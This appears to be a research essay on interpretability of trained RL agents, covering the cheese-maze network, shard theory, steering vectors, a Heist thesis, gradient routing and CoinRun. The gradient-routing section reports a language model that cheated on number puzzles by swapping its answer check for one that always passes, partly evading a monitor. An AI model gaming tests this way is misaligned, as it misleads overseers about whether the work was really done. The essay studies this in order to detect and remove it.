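*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* ends with a hypothesis about how the network chooses a move. Many components respond to different inputs, and each pushes for a particular move. Some push towards the cheese and others towards the corner. The last layers add up these pushes, and the mouse goes wherever the total push is stronger. One reader commented that this was basically the shard theory picture. The author agreed that the theory fitted well but said it had not come to mind while writing the post, so the hypothesis was not an attempt to confirm shard theory.

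But the components that the study found look like direction signals, and the same direction can lead to either goal. If up leads to the corner and right leads to the cheese, channel 121 pushes the mouse towards the corner and channel 73 pushes it towards the cheese. In a maze where the two routes are swapped, the channels do the opposite. Weakening channel 121 would weaken the pull of the corner in the first maze and the pull of the cheese in the second, so editing these channels can't change one goal while leaving the other alone.

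The ablation tests only half of this argument, because it used mazes where going up was mostly a mistake. Testing the other half would require mazes where going up leads to the cheese and going right leads to the corner. If channel 121 helps steer the mouse to both destinations, zeroing it in those mazes should make the mouse reach the cheese less often. If the success rate didn't change, the channel would look more like part of a corner-seeking component.

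Shared direction signals near the output are also compatible with separate goals earlier in the network. Any agent that can move in only four directions has to combine the influences on its choice before it moves, so shard theory doesn't require them to remain separate in the last convolutional layer. The late channels are evidence against a simple version of the theory in which each goal has its own channels all the way to the final layers.

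Even that conclusion is tentative, because the search was likely to find channels that track the mouse's direction of movement. The two mazes in the original pair differ in the route to the cheese, but the cheese is in the same place. A channel that was high whenever the mouse was heading for the cheese, in any direction, would have had similar values in both mazes, so the comparison would have missed it. To find such channels, one would compare two mazes where the mouse goes up from the decision square, but heads for the cheese in one and for the corner in the other.

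Separate pulls could still exist in the seven convolutional layers between the cheese-tracking channels and the direction channels, but this link remains untraced. Neither Mini and colleagues nor the ARENA study connected channel 55 with channel 121. A researcher could write a false cheese position into channel 55 and record what happens to channels 121 and 73. If they changed, the researcher could repeat the test while holding both channels at their original values. If the mouse then ignored the false cheese, that would show that the false cheese's pull depends on those two channels.

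Researchers don't yet know of a set of channels to start from for the corner, so they would have to work backwards. They would take mazes where channel 121 is high because the corner is up, and look in the earlier layers for what makes it high.

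## Whether the channels hold a motive or only a location

Nobody has traced how the later layers use channel 55, so its role is open to interpretation. Mini and colleagues described it as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their forum post thought it was at least as likely to encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is.

The words "belief" and "motive" can suggest too much about a network with no memory. In this section, a belief is a pattern of activations that later layers use as the cheese's location, and a motive is whatever determines how strongly cheese at that location attracts the mouse.

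### The objection

The argument has four steps:

1. Channel 55 follows the cheese.
2. An agent that wants cheese goes where it registers cheese. If it registers the cheese in the wrong place, it will go to the wrong place, although it wants the same thing as before.
3. Clamping a high value in channel 55 often sends the mouse to the wrong place.
4. Clamping may therefore have changed only the agent's belief, so the mouse's new route doesn't show that anyone edited a motive.

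Experiments support the first and third steps, and the second is true of almost any agent that seeks something. The conclusion is only that redirecting the mouse hasn't located a motive to seek cheese. The network may well have one somewhere in its later layers.

A small formula makes the problem clearer. Suppose that the mouse's choice at a decision square follows

$$\log\frac{P(\text{cheese})}{1-P(\text{cheese})}=w\,g(\hat{x})-k$$

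where $\hat{x}$ is the place where the network registers the cheese, $g(\hat{x})$ is how attractive that place is in this maze, $w$ is the weight the network gives to cheese, and $k$ is the pull of the corner. With $w=1$, $g=3$ and $k=1$, the mouse turns towards the cheese with a probability of 0.88. Hiding the cheese reduces $g$ to 0 and the probability to 0.27. Removing the motive reduces $w$ to 0, and the probability is again 0.27. The real network may contain no single number like $w$, but the difficulty is the same: in one maze, losing the belief and losing the motive can look identical.

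The team's summary is close to the objection. It describes the eleven channels as inputs that affect goal-oriented circuits basically by passing on the cheese's location. The post also calls the result conceptually similar to earlier work on CoinRun, in which researchers blinded an agent to objects in the game.

### Two replies

Turner answered that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is should count as changing its cheese-seeking motivation. He uses "motivation" as shorthand for the part of the computation that "locally attracts the agent to a target portion of the maze", where the target follows the cheese if there is any. Channel 55 belongs to that part, so editing it means editing the motivation. He added that every motive must eventually reduce to operations that don't look like motives. In this network, those operations are filters, sums and thresholds.

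The reader accepted this last point, and it does rule out the argument that channel 55 can't be part of a motive because it only encodes a position. But Turner's definition is very wide. It also covers the filters that detect yellow in the first layers, because they help draw the mouse to the cheese. Blinding the network to yellow would then count as changing its motivation, even though blindfolding a person doesn't take away their appetite for a cake they can no longer see.

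In a more specific reply, Grietzer returned to his idea that each channel is a gate to a slightly different cheese-seeking computation. Experiments could refute this idea, and the team had some evidence for it, since clamping channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze. If the eleven channels were interchangeable copies of one belief, it shouldn't matter much which one an experimenter edits.

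But if Grietzer is right, the channels determine when the conditional cheese-seeking starts, and the cheese-seeking itself happens in the later layers. The motive would then lie mostly in those layers, which is compatible with the objection.

### Why the difference matters for control

The reader replied that editing beliefs wouldn't give reliable control over a more capable agent. To get such an agent to put the red balls in the blue basket by editing only its beliefs, someone would have to find false beliefs under which its existing goals lead it to do that. This is easy for a mouse that walks towards cheese, because a false belief about where the cheese is leads to a predictable walk. An agent that makes complicated plans might respond to the same false belief in many ways, and the experimenter would have to anticipate the whole plan. The reader thought that some agents might contain parts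 that allow reliable control, and would call those parts the agent's values.

Turner agreed that edits to beliefs wouldn't scale in this way. He didn't think that redirecting an advanced AI by editing its internal target was very practical either, and said he was more interested in how training builds motivational circuits. This was a reasonable answer about the project's aims, but it weakens his definition. If editing beliefs and editing values give different degrees of control, using one word for both makes it harder to tell which kind of control an edit provides.

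The difference also affects a larger hope in the forum post, where Mini and colleagues proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", that adding and subtracting activation vectors can deeply modify a range of a model's properties, such as niceness, without retraining. Turner gave a 60% probability that the technique could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. He lowered it to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, then raised it to 65% after further results. Mini and colleagues reasoned that if so little work could mostly stamp out cheese-seeking, a simple approach might stamp out deception in more sophisticated models. But subtracting the cheese vector seems mainly to hide the cheese, which is much easier than removing a value, and a tendency to deceive has no position in an image that an experimenter could hide.

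### Experiments that could separate belief from motive

One experiment would be to edit the network so that the mouse stops seeking cheese, then test whether the later layers still encode where the cheese is. The researcher would first train probes to read the cheese's position from those layers in unedited runs. After the edit, the mouse should pass up cheese it would normally take but still find its way to the corner. If the probes could still locate the cheese, the edit would have removed something other than the belief about the cheese's location.

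Probes alone wouldn't be enough, because a probe can read information that the network never uses. The critic, which estimates the reward still to come, could be a further check. If its estimate still rose as the mouse approached the cheese, even though the mouse then walked past it, the network would still be using the cheese's position for something. Mini and colleagues mentioned unreleased work on linear probes and on how well the critic and the action probabilities agree, so they had some of the necessary tools.

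The other experiment would change how strongly the mouse prefers the cheese ($w$) without changing where the network registers it ($\hat{x}$). In one of the team's mazes, the mouse won't make a two-square detour for cheese far from the corner. Strengthening the motive should make it take that detour, and the opposite edit should make it give up cheese it normally fetches. The same edit should work wherever the cheese is, and it should leave the mouse's behaviour unchanged in mazes without cheese. If behaviour changes there, the edit may have weakened the corner's pull, $k$, instead.

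No published maze experiment does either of these things, but several come partway.

| Edit | Effect on the mouse | Does the network still register the cheese? |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp channel 55 at a false position | often goes to the false position | yes, in the other ten channels |
| Subtract the cheese vector | mostly stops seeking cheese | often not, since the effect resembles hiding it |
| Set channel 55 to zero | seeks cheese slightly less | yes, in the other ten channels |
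| Add the top-right vector | ignores the cheese in one example | probably |
| Set channel 121 to zero | finds cheese more often when it is in the bottom right | yes, because the edit comes after the cheese-tracking channels |

Setting channel 55 to zero comes closest to changing the strength of the preference. But an agent with weaker evidence of cheese might also pursue it less, and nobody checked whether the later layers located the cheese as accurately as before.

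The top-right vector made the mouse pass up cheese that the network probably still registered. But the edit made the corner more attractive, so the mouse may still have been drawn to the cheese, only less than to the corner. The edit to channel 121 in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* can't have changed the cheese-tracking channels, because the network computes them earlier. But it removed a signal for going up, which can lead to either goal.

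The unedited network may provide better evidence than any of these edits. Channel 55 marks cheese in the bottom left, where the mouse often ignores it. In the empty room, probes detected distant cheese that hardly affected the mouse's moves. So the network often represents cheese that the mouse doesn't pursue. A shard theorist can accept this, since shards are supposed to depend on the situation, but at least part of that dependence must come from the parts of the network that use the channels.

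The channels could still carry some information about preference. Channel 55's peak might be higher when the mouse goes on to fetch the cheese than when it ignores cheese in the same place in another maze. This could help explain why resampling sometimes changed the preferred move even when the donor had its cheese in the same place, although information about walls could explain that too. Comparing the peaks would test this without any edits.

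### Activations the network never produces

All these interpretations assume that the later layers process edited activations much like natural ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined when this assumption fails. They tested three common editing methods and found that each produced activations outside the network's natural distribution, even when the edits had the intended effect on behaviour.

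Using natural values doesn't fully solve the problem. In one of their examples, a network has two activations that, measured from a central point, always stay within a circle of radius $r$. Both $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ are possible. If an experimenter takes the first number from one and the second from the other, the result is $(r,r)$, whose distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=r\sqrt{2}$$

The maze team's resampling combines the activations of eleven cheese-tracking channels from one maze with those of the other 117 channels from another. Each activation is normal on its own, but the two sets may not fit together. For example, the cheese-tracking channels might mark a spot where the other channels represent a wall.

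An unnatural activation is harmless if the later layers ignore what is unusual about it. The danger is that it switches on what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. They built a small network to demonstrate this. It sorts inputs into classes A and B, and one of its units computes

$$u=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$$

The class A inputs are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and the class B inputs are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The unit $u$ is zero for all four. The average difference between the classes is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$, and adding it to the first class B input gives $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$. This edit changes the network's classification to A, but entirely through $u$, which rises to 0.5. This unit plays no part in recognizing real class A inputs.

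The +5.5 clamp in channel 55 may well have this problem, since it is about nine times the channel's usual peak at the cheese. It is also odd that the mouse can ignore the real cheese when ten other channels still mark it. Perhaps the later layers treat a very high value as unusually strong evidence of cheese, or the clamp affects how strongly the mouse is attracted as well as where it goes. The clamp could also activate units that real cheese never activates, in which case the result would be weak evidence about the agent's beliefs or motives.

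However, unnatural activation values probably don't explain the redirection in general. Clamping all eleven channels at only +1.0 redirected the mouse more effectively than clamping channel 55 at +5.5, and activations from real mazes also redirected it. Subtracting the cheese vector is even less open to this objection, at least at the starting square, where it produces natural activations.

A researcher could record which units in the later layers become active in thousands of unedited mazes, then check whether the clamp activates any others. If it does, they could hold those units at zero and test whether the mouse still goes to the false cheese. Grant and colleagues suggest this kind of audit, as well as moving edited activations back towards the natural range.

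They also warn about dormant changes, edits that have no visible effect in some situations but change behaviour in others. Grietzer noticed no side effects when he set channel 55 to zero, but he looked at dozens of mazes, and side effects could appear in others. Researchers can't test every possible situation, so any claim that an edit affects only cheese-seeking depends partly on which mazes they tried.

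### When an ablation seems to do nothing

Redundancy can cause the opposite problem by hiding the effect of a part that matters. Suppose each of the eleven channels adds 1 to the pull of the cheese, and the corner has a pull of 8. Removing one channel leaves the cheese ahead by 10 to 8, so the mouse still goes to the cheese. Removing four puts the corner ahead by 8 to 7, so the mouse goes to the corner. An experimenter who removed each channel on its own and recorded only where the mouse went would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

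The weak effect of removing channel 55 is therefore poor evidence that the channel is unimportant. The ARENA study had a similar problem when it set sixteen late channels to zero and the mouse still went to the cheese.

Removing more channels at once would help measure redundancy, but it wouldn't settle the dispute about motives. If the mouse ignored the cheese after losing all eleven cheese-tracking channels, the simplest explanation would be that the network no longer registered the cheese well enough. To find a motive, the experimenter would have to remove parts that act after the network has located the cheese, and those parts might be just as redundant.

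### How far an edit's effect generalizes

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks by the evidence they need. They use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which can be applied to the maze as follows:

- **Association:** channel 55 is high where the cheese is.
- **Intervention:** changing channel 55 changes the mouse's moves, on average, in the mazes tested.
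- **Counterfactual:** in this particular maze, the mouse would have gone to the corner if channel 55 had been silent.

Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled data. Such claims are easier to test in the maze network, because an experimenter can rerun it on the same picture with one channel changed. But the experimenter must still decide which values count as "silent" for that channel. Zero, the usual background of -0.2, and the values from a maze without cheese are all reasonable choices, and they could produce different results.

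If changing part of a network changes its behaviour, that change was sufficient in the cases tested. The part may still be unnecessary, because other parts could produce the same behaviour without it. The eleven channels, for example, are probably not the only route by which the cheese influences the mouse.

In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They judged this largely from the verbs, and attribute it to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable results. Mini and colleagues use similar wording in the maze paper when they conclude that they "steered which goals the policy pursued". Their clamping experiments show only that they could often steer where the mouse went. The clamping may have changed where the network represented the cheese without changing the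 mouse's goal.

The team's samples of 100 and 200 mazes are large enough to show that the edits often work in mazes from the same generator. They provide much less evidence about mazes with loops, pictures with two pieces of cheese, or a network with memory that could detect when the cheese wasn't in the expected place.

For steering vectors, Joshi and colleagues distinguish a control handle, which changes behaviour, from a variable that the network itself uses to represent a concept. As evidence that a vector is such a variable, they would want it to work in new conditions, affect only that concept, and ideally combine properly with the network's other computations. The cheese vector meets these criteria fairly well if the concept is "there is cheese at this place". It works in mazes with different walls, leaves the mouse able to navigate, and in at least one maze combines with the top-right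 vector. If the concept is "wanting cheese", the vector fails the first criterion, because it stops working when the cheese is more than a few squares from its original position.

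## Agents trained to seek several targets

The cheese is the only object the mouse can seek in the maze, so the maze can't show whether a network would give each of several objects its own channels. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, examined this question with an agent that has to collect several different objects.

### Keys, locks and a gem

The agent plays Heist, a game from the same collection as the cheese maze. Each level is a maze with a gem and up to three keys. In levels with all three keys, the gem is behind locked doors, and the agent has to collect the blue key, then the green one, then the red one to reach it. The locks force this order, so training never required the agent to weigh one target against another.

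The network is a smaller version of the cheese network, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. It trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of new levels, because it didn't learn a successful policy on a fixed set. It mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99.

The original plan was to study how the agent selects its target, but the agent did not select by efficiency. Even with no locks and a clear path to the gem, it took the blue key first about 93% of the time and strongly favoured the usual order after that.

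A shard theorist might attribute this behavior to a key-collecting shard, since fetching keys led to reward in training and the agent still fetches them where they are useless. An agent whose only goal was the gem could also behave this way if it had never learned that keys are useless without locks.

### The same channels at different levels

The thesis used a T-shaped maze to look for how the network encodes its current target. One object was at the end of an arm, and the agent walked through the maze once, starting at the base. At every step, the experimenter made four versions of the image, with the blue key, green key, red key or gem in the same place, and recorded each channel's average activation for each version.

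The same channels were active for all four objects, though at different levels, so the objects did not each have their own channels. The levels rose and fell together during the walk, with an average correlation between objects of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the next layer, conv4a. The thesis concluded that the size of the activations encodes the target.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the four pictures have the same walls and the same agent on the same path. A channel's averages would probably rise and fall together across the pictures even if the channel responded to only one object. The different levels are stronger evidence, but colour could also explain them, since filters respond differently to a blue key and a red key whether or not the agent is pursuing either. Showing that the levels help select the target required changing them and seeing where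 the agent went.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

The main test used a cross-shaped maze with one object in each of its four arms and no locks. The objects' positions varied between trials. The experimenter picked one layer and added the same constant to every activation in all its channels. (The thesis's short summary describes shifting a channel, but this experiment shifted the whole layer.) The table lists the layers from output to input and shows the highest rates found by trying many constants.

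| Layer | Shift | Object collected first | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key | 94% |
| conv4a | -5.8 | red key | 52% |
| conv4a | best found | gem | 3% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem | 12.2% |
| conv1a | best found | gem | 50% |

An agent that entered arms at random would collect each object about a quarter of the time. The 94% rate for the green key is far above that, and the 75% and 50% rates are also well above it, but the gem rates in conv2a and conv4a are not. Picking the best of many constants also slightly overstates its effect, because some constants do well by luck. The agent usually still reached an object after the shifts, so they did not simply break it, though it more often collected nothing when the shifts were extreme.

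According to the thesis, many other steering methods, including the one used to create the cheese vector, gave much less precise control. The published summary includes no success rates for these methods, so it is unclear how much less precise they were.

In practice, the uniform shift is also a poor way to control an agent in an untested situation. The experimenter has to search for the right constant because it is hard to predict which object each one will lead to.

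### Why a shift might change the target

The thesis explains the effect by how activations change during a normal game. In many channels, activations are strongly negative at the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around it jump to nearly zero. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average activation rose from -12.6 at the start of one episode to -0.8 at the end. Adding a positive constant early in the game may therefore make the layer's activations resemble those from a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next.

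The numbers fit this reasonably well for the green key. Channel 18 rose by 11.8 over an episode in which the agent collected three keys, or roughly 4 per key, which is close to the +4.8 shift that led to the green key. The conv2a results are also in the expected order, with the red key at +0.30 and the gem at +0.40.

The red key is an exception in conv4a. If higher activations meant a later stage, a larger positive shift should have led to it, but the best rate came from a shift of -5.8. The thesis tentatively suggests that the signal may wrap around in some way.

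There is a simpler possibility. Adding the same number everywhere in one layer doesn't change the next layer evenly. If $x_c(i)$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $i$, and $b$ is the constant, a filter in the next layer with weights $w_c(j)$ computes

$$y'(i)=\sum_{c,j} w_c(j)\,\bigl(x_c(i+j)+b\bigr)=y(i)+b\sum_{c,j} w_c(j)$$

A shift of $b$ changes each filter's output by $b$ times the sum of that filter's weights. For example, a shift of +4.8 raises the output of a filter whose weights add up to 2 by 9.6, and lowers the output of one whose weights add up to -1 by 4.8. If the network sets negative numbers to zero before this step, the changes are less regular, but they still differ between filters. The same holds for a fully connected layer.

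A uniform shift is therefore a steering vector that is unusually simple to construct. A positive shift might strengthen some later circuits and weaken others, and a negative shift would roughly reverse these effects, which could explain why the red key appeared on the negative side. The fact that one number describes the edit doesn't imply that the network chooses its target that way.

### Making parts of the maze unattractive

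Another experiment used values closer to the network's normal activations, setting them to zero in three of the four arms and leaving the fourth unchanged. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the unedited arm every time. This held when the objects changed places, so the edit repelled the agent from a region regardless of what was there. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough for a 100% success rate, and leaving out one of them could lower the rate by up to 25%.

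Zero is within these channels' normal range, so setting them to zero gives better causal evidence than the large shifts. But zero in all thirteen channels at once may still be unusual for an arm that holds an uncollected key. The edit also erases both positive and negative values. Networks of this kind often discard negative values before the next layer, and if this one does, the edit's effect must come from erasing the positive values.

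The thesis describes the negative values both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing future objectives, and these descriptions don't quite agree. The experiment favours the first, because removing a suppression should have made the edited arms more attractive.

As with the clamps in the cheese maze, the edit may have changed a belief rather than a motive. It also can't make the agent prefer green keys to blue ones wherever they are, because it acts on locations.

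### Several goals without several components

If one shared quantity selects the target, an agent can pursue different things in different situations without a separate component for each. It could have one navigation routine and a variable that sets its target. Such an agent would pass the behavioural tests for having several goals and for choosing between them based on the situation. It would fail the test of separability, because changing the shared variable to make the blue key less attractive would make something else more attractive. At +4.8, the green key gains almost exactly as much as the blue key loses.

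Separate circuits could still read the shared variable later in the network. One might respond to strongly negative values and steer the agent to the blue key, while another might respond to slightly higher values and steer it to the green key. A further experiment offers some support for this, because clamping one location in one channel to different ranges of values sent the agent to different objects. However, most of the successful clamps were beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal values, so the agent may never use such circuits in ordinary play.

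The thesis also used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of units, only a few of which should be active at once. Each new unit was meant to represent one object even if the original channels didn't, but the new units showed the same overlapping pattern. The autoencoders preserved 99.6% of the agent's performance in conv4a and 102% in conv3a, so they kept most of what the agent needed. But reconstruction would also be near-perfect if the pressure towards sparsity was too weak and the autoencoders mostly copied the original channels. The autoencoders also covered only these two layers, and the separate circuits in question could lie after them.

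Linear probes identified the current target most accurately in conv3a (99.3%), and their accuracy fell to 76.8% in the second fully connected layer. Their accuracy at predicting the direction of movement rose from 42.7% in conv2a to 67.3% in that same fully connected layer. This rough evidence suggests that the network determines its target before its direction of movement. The cheese network similarly ends in direction signals that serve more than one destination.

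The probes are less trustworthy at the two ends of the network. In conv1a, five channels each identified the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five did the same for the red key and three for the gem, yet a probe on the whole layer was only 20% accurate. A linear probe can ignore channels it doesn't need, so this low score suggests a problem with the probe's training. The single-channel results still show that the network first detects different objects separately and then merges the signals, which is close to having modular perception without modular values.

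A better test of the reply would look for parts of the later layers that matter for only one object. The experimenter would remove a group of units and check whether the agent stopped going for the green key but still fetched the blue key as well as before. The experimenter would check for the green-key effect both after a +4.8 shift and in normal games once the blue key was gone. The next step would be to look for a group with the opposite effect. If there were none, a shared navigation routine would be the more likely explanation.

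It is uncertain how far these findings apply beyond Heist. The thesis examined one small network, mostly at a single point in its training. The behaviour of individual channels drifted with further training, although the broader pattern persisted. The thesis contrasts this network's shared channels with the dedicated ones in the cheese-maze network and suggests that the difference comes from having several objectives. But Heist also has a fixed order of targets, and its network has a third as many convolutional layers as the maze network, which may have forced it to reuse channels.

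*Searching for Goals* examined a larger agent, a transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, using a buffer of past observations. The agent's immediate reactions depended on its current goal, and an experimenter could partly redirect them. The study found no long-range reasoning that could be redirected in the same way. The partial redirection is consistent with a shared variable that sets the goal, but also with separate circuits with one easily edited input.

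### Building the separation in

Researchers can also make a network modular on purpose. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler, Turner and colleagues (2024) did this by controlling which weights each experience can change. In ordinary training, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change, and every weight can change after every experience. Gradient routing sets parts of that list to zero, depending on the experience. The network computes its output as usual, but only the weights in the chosen part are updated.

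The team tested this on a 5×5 grid with two special squares, Diamond and Ghost, placed at random. The agent moved one square at a time, and an episode ended when it reached either special square or after 32 steps. The team wanted it to go to Diamond and not to Ghost, but could only sometimes tell which one it had reached. Each special square was under oversight with probability $p$, and the agent could see which squares were.

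The policy network had two separate parts, called experts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. For a state $s$, the mixture was

$$\Gamma(s)\,E_D(s)+(1-\Gamma(s))\,E_G(s)$$

where $E_D$ and $E_G$ are the outputs of the Diamond and Ghost experts, and $\Gamma(s)$ is the gate's output, between 0 and 1. Reaching either square earned a reward of 1. When the agent reached a square under oversight, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and an extra training term pushed the gate towards that expert. After other episodes, the whole network learned as usual. Once training was over, the team fixed the gate at 1, which switched off the Ghost expert.

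Cloud and colleagues compared the routed agent with agents trained on the same labels in two ordinary ways. One method punished the agent for reaching Ghost under oversight and rewarded it for reaching anything else. That agent learned to avoid Ghost under oversight, but without oversight it went to Ghost when Ghost was closer than Diamond. The other method trained the agent only on episodes with a known outcome, and below 40% oversight the agent failed to learn the shortest path to Diamond. With 5% oversight, the routed agent did about as well as these agents did with 30%, and it had some success even at 1%. Each comparison used 328 million steps of play.

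The agent still lost some reward because it walked onto Ghost when Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond, but it almost never sought out Ghost as a destination. Its training had rewarded reaching either target and never taught it to avoid one, so removing its pursuit of Ghost left it indifferent to Ghost rather than averse to it.

### What imposed modules say about natural ones

This agent meets much of the separability test that the cheese agent has not met. Switching off one expert stops the agent from pursuing one target but leaves it able to pursue the other. But the designers supplied the two experts, the labels that determined which expert would learn, and the pressure on the gate to distinguish between them. The result therefore shows that a network can have separate components for separate goals, but not that it will develop them without this kind of design.

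The team's controls are, if anything, evidence against this, since ordinary reward did not reliably put one goal in each expert, even in a network built with two. When the team kept the two experts and the gate but left out the routing, the experts did not reliably specialize. When it kept the routing but fixed the gate at an equal mixture, early in training the experts specialized a little, but on average this faded.

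*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar control for a language model. The researchers added two sets of neurons to an 8-billion-parameter model and trained it on number puzzles in which it could cheat, for example by replacing the test of its answer with one that always passes. A monitor caught only this kind of cheating. When it did, the researchers used routing, which let only one of the two sets learn from the episode, and they removed that set after training. The removal reduced cheating from as much as 38% of attempts to nearly zero. A model trained without routing had the same added neurons and lost one set in the same way, but it still cheated on about 22% of attempts. It solved as many puzzles as the routed model, so general ability doesn't explain the difference.

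These controls are evidence against the idea that training alone will sort goals into the compartments a designer provides. They are weaker evidence against shards, because an unrouted network could still contain separable parts that don't match those compartments. Nobody looked for such parts in the unrouted gridworld agents. Ward and colleagues also describe the gridworld experiment as a toy setting, with a network of 273,000 parameters.

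Routed networks could still help test the methods used in the maze work. An experimenter could take one network with imposed modules and another without, hide which was which, and apply the same channel searches, clamps and steering vectors to both. If the results looked alike, those methods could not detect separate goals, and the same results in the cheese agent would be little evidence of whether it had any.

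Cloud and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from dispositions, which is close to the distinction between beliefs and motives in the maze debate. Detecting a red tile and finding the shortest path to it is a capability, while choosing that path over one to a blue tile is a disposition. In the gridworld, each expert received the full observation directly, so it had to learn both, and switching it off removed both. The experiment therefore didn't show that one can remove a preference without removing the knowledge it relies on. The team expects dispositions to be easier to separate during training than overlapping capabilities, but warns that removing one could leave the rest of the network to act in situations it never learned to handle.

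The team proposed an effect called absorption, which could eventually support shard theory. Once routing has made some units useful for a behaviour, those units also contribute on unlabelled examples, so training does less to build the same behaviour elsewhere in the network. If this also happens without routing, a part that became slightly specialized by chance would tend to take on more of the same learning, and modules could grow on their own. The gridworld result is poor evidence for absorption, because the gate already steered unlabelled episodes towards one expert or the other. Ward and colleagues looked for absorption in small language-model experiments and did not find the strong separation in gradient sizes that earlier work had reported. They also give two other reasons why a model might learn less from undetected cheating. It may cheat in the detectable way so often that it seldom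 does anything else, or the removable neurons may already make the undetected cheating likely, which leaves little for the rest of the model to learn.

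## What other trained agents represent: objects, plans and maps

Researchers have found parts of several other trained agents that they can read and edit. How strongly such a part supports the existence of shards depends on what it represents. It may represent an object, such as a coin, or a move the agent plans to make. A goal would have to determine what attracts the agent and how strongly, so neither of these is a goal. The agents in this section have many parts that represent objects or planned moves, but parts that represent goals are much harder to identify.

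### Objects in CoinRun

In CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level runs to the end even when the coin is somewhere else. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network they had trained on the ordinary game for about 2 billion time steps. It had five convolutional layers and no memory, and failed about one level in 200.

They started with the critic. The coin is the only source of reward, so the critic's output is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted for time. To find out which activations raise or lower this estimate, the team used integrated gradients. Let $A(x)$ be a layer's activations on the picture $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the computation, from that layer to the critic's estimate. The method scales the activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each one along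 the way:

$$\text{attribution}(x)=A(x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The results add up to $F(A(x))-F(0)$, so each one can be read as an activation's positive or negative contribution to the estimate.

The team then used a statistical method to reduce the attributions from a few thousand pictures to a few recurring patterns. In the third convolutional layer, these patterns matched objects in the game. One responded to buzzsaws (obstacles that kill the agent), one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to the agent or enemies moving right. Patterns that matched objects were much harder to find in the other layers.

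To check this reading, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to make it blind to one kind of object at a time. Each pattern is a direction $v$ in the space of channels. They multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. Each direction consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit nearly amounted to disconnecting that channel from the next layer. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by the object that the agent hit.

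| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were well targeted. Blinding the network to buzzsaws made it hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often, but didn't make it hit enemies more often. Blinding it to enemies moving left also increased collisions with enemies moving right, but enemies can turn round, so the agent may hit an enemy it failed to see before the turn. These results are stronger evidence than the ablation of channel 55 in the maze network because they include counts of other kinds of failure after each edit.

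The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible in the game raised the failure rate to 32.20%, and the edit produced about 39% of that increase. By repeating the procedure, the team couldn't raise this share beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws, much as the maze network probably has ways to track cheese besides the eleven channels.

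The edits stopped the network from detecting buzzsaws, so the dispute about whether the cheese channels represent a motive or only a location applies here too.

### Whether CoinRun agents represent the coin

This network's coin pattern is surprising because the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level unless it happens to bump into it. One possible explanation is that the attributions were for the critic, which doesn't choose the moves, so the coin pattern could raise the critic's estimate without attracting the agent. The two published edits removed buzzsaws and enemies, so they don't show how the coin pattern affects the agent's moves.

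The pattern may also respond less to the coin itself than to a coin in its usual surroundings. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues report that the critic's estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, as a coin.

In a later paper, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on the ordinary game, then moved the coin and let the agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. They wanted the first agent to ask as soon as it came across the moved coin. When they let it ask whenever it was unsure of its next move, it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had missed the coin.

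To test how well asking for help could work, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the levels with moved coins. At each step, these policies chose only whether the agent or the helper should make the next move. The policy that received the picture called the helper 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy that received the activations from the agent's second-to-last layer called the helper 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It seemed to ask near ledges, where the coin often was, whether or not there was a coin. They took this to suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

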